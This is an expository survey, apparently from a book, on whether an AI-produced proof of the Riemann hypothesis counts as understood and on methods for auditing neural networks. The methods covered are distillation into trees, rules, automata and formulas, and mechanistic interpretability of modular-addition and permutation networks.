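The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling such a result a proof in the full sense. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because each reader can, in principle, check every step alone, and so has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't rest on anyone's word. For that, the proof has to be intelligible and contain ideas that people can pass on and discuss. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that formal ones are much better suited to mechanical checking. But mechanical checking doesn't require anyone to understand the argument, so it can leave the reader with a true statement and no insight into it.

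This objection is close to Tymoczko's complaint about the four colour theorem. It is a better argument that the proof gives little insight than that people shouldn't believe it. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, whereas most mathematicians can't check a specialist paper outside their field. Being readable is also little guarantee that a proof is correct. On the same day, 20 November, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers who used AI models had told Vakil of problems in it, according to Torres.

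De Toffoli and Duede were right about insight. In late November, nobody could explain the whole proof, not even Alpöge, who admitted that he had not mastered large parts of it.

The usual reply is that explanation can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, and Alpöge plans talks and a proper paper. In Tao's stages, verification came before exposition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks it will take years to distil the ideas. Mathematicians are clearly interested. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

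The reply is a forecast, and the older cases support it only in part. The four colour theorem has had a certificate since 2005 but still lacks a proof that people can check by hand. The Riemann proof has a better chance of getting one because it consists largely of general theory, which mathematicians already know how to teach, rather than casework. The first rewrite removed more than 99 percent of the proof in five days. The main uncertainty is the chain of theta lifts, because it is new and none of the guides yet derives the bound that comes from it.

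## Copying a network's behaviour into a simpler model

Lean can check that a shortened proof still proves its theorem, but no equivalent check exists for most trained networks. A researcher who replaces a network with a simpler model usually has to measure how often the two agree on a chosen set of inputs.

Most of the methods in this section use distillation, which copies a network's behaviour without trying to explain its weights. They run the network, called the teacher, on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a second model, the student, to reproduce them.

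### What the student learns from

A network that sorts images into classes computes a score zᵢ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the image is a handwritten 2, and the scores are 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 percent. At T = 5 they are 68, 21 and 11 percent. The order is the same, but at the higher temperature the student can easily pick up that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The bare label "2" leaves that out.

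The student minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = α · (−log q_correct) + (1 − α) · T² · (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ).

The first part gets smaller as the student gives the correct class a higher probability at temperature 1. The second compares the teacher's probabilities pᵢ with the student's qᵢ at the higher temperature, and is smallest when they match. Raising the temperature reduces the second part's effect on the weights by a factor of about T², so it is multiplied by T² to compensate. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct labels counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities.

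They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A network with two layers of 1,200 units each made 67 errors. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units each made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20.

The small network is nearly as good as its teacher, but it is no easier to audit. It has about 1.3 million weights to the teacher's 2.4 million, and nobody can read either set. Distillation helps an auditor only if the student has a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, a finite automaton or a formula.

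### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a leaf gives the result. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, copied a network that classifies images of digits into a kind of tree that gradient descent can train. Each question uses a filter, which is a grid of weights w the size of the image, and a number b. An image x goes right with probability σ(x·w + b), where x·w is the sum of each pixel times its weight, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds probabilities for the ten digits, which are the same for every image. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves at once to match a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. The tree's answer comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach.

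A tree with eight levels of questions classified 94.45 percent of the MNIST test images correctly when trained on labels alone, and 96.76 percent with distillation from a neural network. The network reached 99.21 percent, so it and the distilled tree must disagree on at least 2.45 percent of the images. Each question uses a filter that readers can view as a picture. In a smaller tree, one filter separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. But fully explaining one of the larger tree's classifications involves eight filters with 784 weights each.

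*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies programs that play games or control machines into decision trees. Its trees use simpler tests, such as whether a ball's speed is above some threshold. Copying a player is harder than copying a classifier, because one wrong move can lead to positions that never come up in games played by the original program, called the teacher. An older method, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the current tree play, recording what the teacher would have done in each position, and growing a new tree from all the data so far. VIPER does the same but gives more weight to positions where a bad move would most reduce future reward, as estimated by the teacher.

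Bastani and colleagues measured how large a decision tree must be to reach a given score in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The trees received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, the last point makes the tree six times as large. The table measures fidelity only indirectly, because it records how well the trees play, not how often they choose the teacher's move. For a simulated running robot, even a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4 percent less reward than the network.

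Decision trees copied from a network can be larger than they need to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. However, finding a good tree is computationally hard in general. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a faster algorithm, but it needs the network's internal activity as well as its outputs.

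A large tree can also be readable but too big to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always list the conditions that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but can't work through the whole tree to find what it will do.

### Rule lists

Any decision tree can become a set of if–then rules, one for each leaf, by joining the conditions on the path to that leaf. VIPER's 31-node tree for Pong gives 16 rules, and the 769-node tree gives 385.

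In a rule list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the output. This order can make the list shorter, since later rules needn't repeat exceptions that earlier ones have dealt with. But it also means that a reader has to know the first 39 rules to interpret the 40th correctly.

Other methods fit rules without first building a tree for the whole task. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* cites SCoBots, a 2024 game-playing system that uses the tool ECLAIRE to produce rules matching a trained network.

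### Finite automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, each time updating an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. A finite automaton works the same way but has a limited number of states. Two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because the automaton only has to switch states whenever it reads a 1.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network gives the answer. After enough of these queries, the algorithm builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers. An equivalence query tests whether this automaton agrees with the network on every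 string and, if not, gives a string on which they differ.

No one knows a practical way to answer the second kind of question exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They divide the network's possible internal states into a few regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They then look for a string on which the two automata disagree and run the network on it. If the first automaton was wrong, the algorithm uses the string as a counterexample to build a better one. If the rougher automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and continue.

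In one experiment, researchers trained nine networks on random languages that a ten-state automaton can recognize. Within 30 seconds, the method produced automata that agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of test strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. Eight of the nine automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155.

Even when the method failed to find a small automaton, it could show an auditor that a network was unreliable. Another network was trained to recognize simple email addresses and scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In less than two seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method's last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could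 represent what this network had learned.

### Formulas

Symbolic regression is a search for a simple formula that fits some data. The number of possible formulas grows so quickly with the number of variables that the search works only on small problems. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to break a large problem into small ones.

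One part of the network computes a message, a short list of numbers, for each pair of neighbouring objects. The network adds up the messages each object receives, and another part turns the total into a prediction. A penalty during training leaves only a few informative numbers in the messages. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each part separately. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, this means trying two billion formulas, while searching for both together would mean trying a billion billion pairs.

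Cranmer and colleagues applied this to a simulated universe containing 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. They wanted to predict δ, which measures how much denser than average a halo's surroundings are, and obtained

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇).

Here M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the C's are seven fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand. Readers can see from the formula that heavy, nearby neighbours matter most, although Cranmer and colleagues left the meaning of some other features for later study.

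They then trained a new network without the densest halos, about a fifth of the total, and again extracted a formula, which had the same form as before. On the halos used in training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to only 0.089. The formula therefore predicts the excluded halos more accurately than the network does, but it is a poor guide to how the network behaves on unusual inputs.

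### Replacing the network or explaining it

If people use the student in place of the network, they only need to audit the student. Bastani and colleagues did this with a simplified version of Pong. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in the test games, but a program that searched all the allowed starting positions found a case in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. After they added one node to the tree, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. This proof applies only to the tree. The original network had handled the failing case correctly, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it failed elsewhere.

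Replacing a network with a simpler model often reduces accuracy, as with the soft tree for digits. If people keep using the network, the student helps an auditor only as far as it matches the network's behaviour, and a close match is hard to achieve even without a limit on size. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students with the same design as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. Student and teacher agreed on over 99 percent of test images for a small digit classifier, but on far fewer for a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training data. A key reason was that gradient descent failed to find the matching weights.

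Some of these students were more accurate than their teachers, which was possible only because they did not copy them exactly. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher faithfully. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), where students and teachers had the same design, closer agreement with the teacher went along with larger gains in accuracy on small datasets, but agreement never reached 100 percent.

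### Agreement for different reasons

Agreement can also overstate how well a student has copied its teacher. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate must agree on at least 90 percent of inputs, even if neither learned from the other, because each is wrong on only 5 percent. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues train a second student on an unrelated teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general accuracy and not from copying.

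Even perfect agreement on a test set doesn't mean the student and teacher use the same evidence. Suppose every wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow and every dog on grass. A network might classify the animals only by the background, while a tree trained to copy it classifies them by their ears. The two would agree on every photograph, but the tree would give the auditor a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how the network works. A photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the difference, but the collection doesn't contain one. Frosst and Hinton acknowledge that their tree mimics the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way".

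Language models write out their reasoning, so a student and its teacher can be roughly compared on more than their answers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students' reasoning more like their teachers' than ordinary training did. But this similarity correlated only weakly with the students' performance, and the correlation was not statistically significant, so a student can do well without reasoning much like its teacher. However, the measures compare wording and approximate meaning, so they may miss cases where two models make the same argument differently.

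### Rare behaviour

Auditors often care most about behaviour that occurs on very few inputs, such as a dangerous failure or a response to a hidden trigger. A small student model is likely to lose this behaviour first. In a decision tree, for example, a branch that handles one input in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the agreement rate, so a program that limits the tree's size is likely to remove it. Random testing is unlikely to reveal the loss. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 percent chance of including such a case.

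A high average can hide a problem. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, the student still classified 97.9 percent of the test digits correctly but got 133 of the 1,010 images of 3s wrong. Increasing its score for "3" by a fixed amount reduced those errors to 14, so the student had learned a good deal about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. But making this correction required knowing which digit was missing.

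In a game, one rare mistake can lose the whole game. Bastani and colleagues give an example that works like a corridor, with the player starting in the middle. The best exit is a side door near the left end, and an exit at the right end is worth almost as much. The teacher network walks left and takes the side door. If each half of the corridor takes 100 moves, a student model that always goes left makes the teacher's choice on 99 of its 100 moves but misses the door and scores nothing. A student that always goes right agrees with the teacher on only one move but gets nearly the full score.

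VIPER's weighting is meant for such cases, since the position beside the door would get a large weight. But the weights come from the teacher's estimates of how harmful a mistake would be, so the student may still lose behaviour whose importance the teacher underestimates. Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples doesn't need those estimates, because it looks for any disagreement between the simpler model and the network, but it becomes very slow when the network's behaviour is complicated.

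### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The student can also be a person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without human examples and plays better than any person.

The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, which is a list of numbers for each chess position. They represented each concept as a list of weights, most of them zero, that turns this activity into a single score. They chose the weights so that the score was higher along the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred than along worse sequences it had considered. This produced candidate concepts that nobody had to name in advance.

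Many of the candidate concepts might have been meaningless, so Schut and colleagues discarded any that another network, with no prior knowledge of the concept, failed to learn from example positions. They also kept only concepts that seemed to be present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one position, most players would continue attacking the king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead brings its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which looks too slow but is the only way to keep the advantage.

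All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before it. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because if each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Schut and colleagues had no untaught group for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from practice or easier puzzles. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they write only that the results "suggest an improvement".

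The study also covers a small and favourable part of what the network learned. The filter kept concepts that were easy to teach, and the pupils were among the best chess players in the world. Results from a different chess network suggest that much of the rest may be harder to extract. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could detect familiar ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in that network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

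Schut and colleagues found it hard to name their concepts without oversimplifying them. The players learned from examples and said afterwards that they appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but this didn't produce a written rule that others could check against the network.

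## Reading a learned algorithm from the weights

Researchers have written down the rule learned by a network much smaller than AlphaZero. They wanted to describe how the network reaches its answers as well as what the answers are, so they worked from its weights and internal activity, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113. The task is useful because it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can compare an explanation with the network's behaviour on all of them.

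### From memorizing to generalizing

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. It receives two numbers and an equals sign. A table of weights, the embedding, turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads mix the two lists in proportions that depend on the inputs. Each of 512 neurons then computes a weighted sum of the result and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't, a rule called ReLU. The last weights turn the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network picks the answer with the highest score. The network has about 227,000 weights.

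Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. The network soon memorized the training pairs, getting all of them right but doing badly on the test pairs. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

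Grokking depends on the amount of data. The network generalized at once when trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs, but when trained on 20 percent or less, it still hadn't generalized after 40,000 passes. It never generalized without weight decay or a similar pressure toward simplicity. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing takes more total weight for every extra pair, while an algorithm takes the same amount however many pairs there are, so the algorithm needs less weight once there is enough data. The minimum description length principle also favors the algorithm when there is enough data, but it counts bits, whereas weight decay penalizes large weights.

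### The algorithm

The first clue was in the embedding. Nanda and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 values as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the input runs from 0 to 113, and there are 56 frequencies to choose from. The embedding made noticeable use of only six, and only five of those mattered later in the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The neurons' outputs and the final scores were periodic too. This suggested trigonometry, and the researchers worked out the following steps, where w stands for 2πk/113:

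1. For each of the five frequencies, the embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these by the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last weights combine the results with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to get cos(w(a + b − c)).
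4. The score of c is the sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is 0 or a whole number of turns. The correct answer makes a + b − c either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1.

We can picture each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. At frequency 14, each step of 1 moves the point 14/113 of a turn. The number 100 is then 44/113 of a turn from the start, and 50 is at 22/113. Adding the two angles gives 66/113, which is the position of 37, the correct answer. Because a full turn leads back to the start, adding the angles needs no separate step to take the remainder.

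But 45 sits at 65/113, right beside 37, so this circle can hardly tell the right answer from one that is off by 8. On the circle for frequency 35, the same two answers are almost opposite each other. Adding up several frequencies therefore separates answers that any single frequency would confuse:

| Frequency k | Correct answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
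| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

On frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores less than 0.002 above the next-best answer. When all five frequencies are added together, the strongest wrong answer is off by 16, and the correct answer scores 2.41 above it. These totals weight every frequency equally, although the network weights some more than others.

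The second step requires multiplication, which is awkward for a network that mostly adds. Two of the attention heads do much of this multiplication. Each mixes the two lists in a proportion that is a wave in a and b. The lists also contain waves, so mixing them multiplies one wave by another. The other two heads appear only to amplify the five frequencies.

### How well the account fits

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. They also fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's scores for every combination of a, b and c, and it explained 95 percent of the variation.

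The neurons fit less completely. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variation. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3 percent and accuracy didn't change.

These tests are good evidence that the five frequencies produce the right answers. They also show that the account isn't an exact copy of the network, because its loss is lower than the network's. Some of what the account leaves out is probably left over from memorization. The omission is harmless here because the network rarely makes mistakes, but in another network the omitted part might cause the mistakes.

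Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could trace them back through training. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies did little harm on the training pairs, so the network was relying on memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm although test performance had not yet improved, so the algorithm was forming gradually well before it showed in the network's answers. The sudden improvement came afterward, as weight decay cleared away the memorized answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. But researchers usually need the finished network to know what to track, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

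Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which the first network used. An auditor can therefore reuse the formula but has to find the frequencies separately for each network. The formula's fit also varies. For a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, it explained only 64 percent of the variation in the scores, although the network was more than 99.95 percent accurate.

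Theorists have begun to explain where the frequencies come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to the random starting weights, which determine each neuron's final frequency. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a simplified network that receives each number as a mixture of waves, and predicts that the network learns the strongest wave first.

### A second algorithm for addition

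In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They call Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the other one the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is the midpoint between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)), with w = 2πk/59.

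All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the direction of the line reveals the sum. To read off the direction, the network has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score of answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

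The first factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. If a and b lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and this circle gives very little information about the answer, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

This difference lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues took a network whose attention heads always mixed the two inputs equally and reduced its embedding to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, researchers might have taken 75 percent as rough confirmation of the Clock.

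Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step only by running the neurons on every possible input and confirming that the outputs were right, so this part of their explanation was still a lookup table. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the neurons do the doubling. Each neuron responds to a different direction, and the weighted sum of their outputs approximates an integral proportional to the cosine of the doubled angle.

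Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues found that giving attention heads more freedom to adjust their mixing favoured the Clock, while more neurons and wider layers favoured the Pizza. Many networks used neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

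Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number below 15. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors as 15 can. But a neuron of frequency 15 repeats about every 59/15, or 3.93, steps, so if it responds strongly to a number, it also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below. Each frequency therefore narrows down the answer a little, much as a remainder would. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also treats the distinction cautiously, describing the two kinds of network only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas.

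The abstract description is shorter and covers more networks, so it is better for learning what those networks have in common. But it omits the Pizza algorithm's weakness with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, which an auditor would need to know to predict for which inputs a particular network's output is least certain.

### The same waves in other tasks

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) showed that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime runs a Clock on the numbers' discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm is its place in a list of powers. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 4 has logarithm 4. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. The product of 2 and 4 therefore has logarithm 6, which belongs to 1, and 8 does leave remainder 1 when divided by 7. An earlier study by Furuta and colleagues had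 found that networks trained on multiplication used all the frequencies with no clear pattern, which made it look much messier than addition. Nguyen showed that this came from the way researchers had ordered the numbers. When they are ordered by discrete logarithm, only a few frequencies remain.

The network was the same in both studies, but it looked incompressible until someone described it using the right concept, which mathematicians already had.

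The circuit for addition can also appear inside a network that does more than add. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a network trained on a task that combines several steps of arithmetic. In that network, a neuron's inputs almost perfectly match a formula that Andrey Gromov had derived for networks that only add. Researchers have found similar waves in large language models that do arithmetic.

### Rival accounts of permutation networks

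Addition modulo 113 is a group, and networks can learn others. One is the group of 120 permutations of five objects, where "multiplying" two permutations means doing one after the other. Two teams studied networks of the same design that had learned this group and came to different conclusions.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network uses a group representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In this account, the embedding stores the matrices, the neurons multiply them, and the last weights score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found is a special case.

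Traces of two representations explained 85 percent of the variation in the main network's scores, and using only those traces lowered the loss by 70 percent. Removing the neurons' component for the larger of the two products ρ(ab) ruined performance. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on six other groups and concluded that all of these networks used the algorithm. However, networks with different starting weights learned different representations.

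Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found no sign that the neurons multiplied matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is just 1 or −1. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct values from each input. Suppose a neuron tests whether the object in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first permutation moves that object to an intermediate position, and the second moves the object in some intermediate position to position 5. The object from position 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when the two intermediate positions are the same. One input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its intermediate position, and the other contributes the negative of the value for its own, so the two contributions cancel when the positions match.

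Each possible middle position defines a set of permutations called a coset. A ReLU neuron ignores negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the answers to all 25 questions of this kind identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues then tested their account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of the contributions from one input cut accuracy to 0 percent, but reversing both left it at 100 percent, because matching values still cancelled. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which is expected if neurons are meant to detect any nonzero sum, but which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

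They also explained why the matrix account had seemed to fit. The number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), so the scores look as if they came from traces even if the network never multiplies matrices. Much of the original evidence was therefore consistent with both accounts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the two teams had each seen part of the structure. The paper describes a network trained on permutations of four objects, in which four vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrix for each permutation turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. These matrices make up the representation that Chughtai and colleagues noticed. But a neuron's response to an input depends only on where the permutation sends one particular corner. The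 response is therefore the same for every permutation in a coset, which is what Stander and colleagues noticed.

Wu and colleagues used their combined account to prove how accurate the networks are. The proofs guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of their networks on five objects, while the earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. This favours the combined account, but more than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since taken a different approach, proving theorems about what training produces.

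The dispute suggests that it may be even harder to verify explanations of larger networks. Both teams could test every input, and mathematicians have studied permutations for centuries, but Stander and colleagues still found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident in their conclusions.

### Whether a network has only one explanation

More careful work reconciled the accounts in that dispute, but this isn't guaranteed in every case. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for networks with several incompatible explanations, choosing networks small enough to test every candidate explanation.

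Their first example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first searched for every part of the network that still gave all the right answers when they removed the rest, and found 85. Each part could be consistently read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

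They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. This test was stricter because when they overwrote a value in the network, the output had to change just as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one.

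XOR is an extreme case because many explanations can fit its only four possible inputs. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Modular addition has thousands of inputs, which should rule out many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working parts in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, so the problem isn't confined to tiny logical tasks.

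They leave open whether it matters. An explanation can be useful if it predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to changes, even if another explanation does this equally well. For an audit, this becomes a problem when two explanations fit all the tests so far but predict different results for a new input or a proposed repair. The best response is to test a case where the predictions differ, as Stander and colleagues did when they replaced ReLU.

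## Turning trained networks into readable programs

Researchers explained the addition and permutation networks by hand, in formulas and prose. Program extraction is meant to automate that work and produce readable code that does what the network does. An auditor can run the code alongside the network and look for inputs on which their outputs differ.

### Recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced a fully automatic method, MIPS, in *Opening the AI black box*. It produces Python code from recurrent networks, the kind that update an internal state as they read. MIPS starts from examples of a task, such as pairs of binary numbers with their sums, and goes through four steps:

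1. It trains networks of many sizes on the examples and looks for the smallest one that gets every test case right.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs. For example, doubling one number in the internal state and halving every weight that reads it changes nothing. Training stops at an arbitrary one of these settings. MIPS moves to a tidier one and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
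3. It collects the network's internal states and looks for a pattern in them. States of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS relabels them 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the states instead form two, four or eight clusters, it treats them as one, two or three bits. The network is now a finite automaton, like those that Weiss and colleagues extracted by querying networks from outside.
4. It searches for simple formulas that reproduce the automaton's table of updates, and puts them into a Python loop.

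For binary addition, the internal states formed four clusters, or two bits. The core of the extracted program is two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

`c` and `d` are the current digits of the two numbers, and `b` is the carry from the previous step. The first line gives the next digit of the sum, which is 1 when an odd number of `b`, `c` and `d` are 1. The second gives the new carry, which is 1 when at least two of them are. This is the method children learn at school, but in base 2. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a program-verification tool, to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set. The proof doesn't cover the network, which might still behave differently on untested inputs.

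The simplification step makes the extracted programs much easier to read. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS extracted a program whose five variables start at values such as 198 and −11 and change by rules such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The constants cancel, so the program gives the right answers, but a reader would struggle to see why. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both versions are lossless and have nearly the same number of lines.

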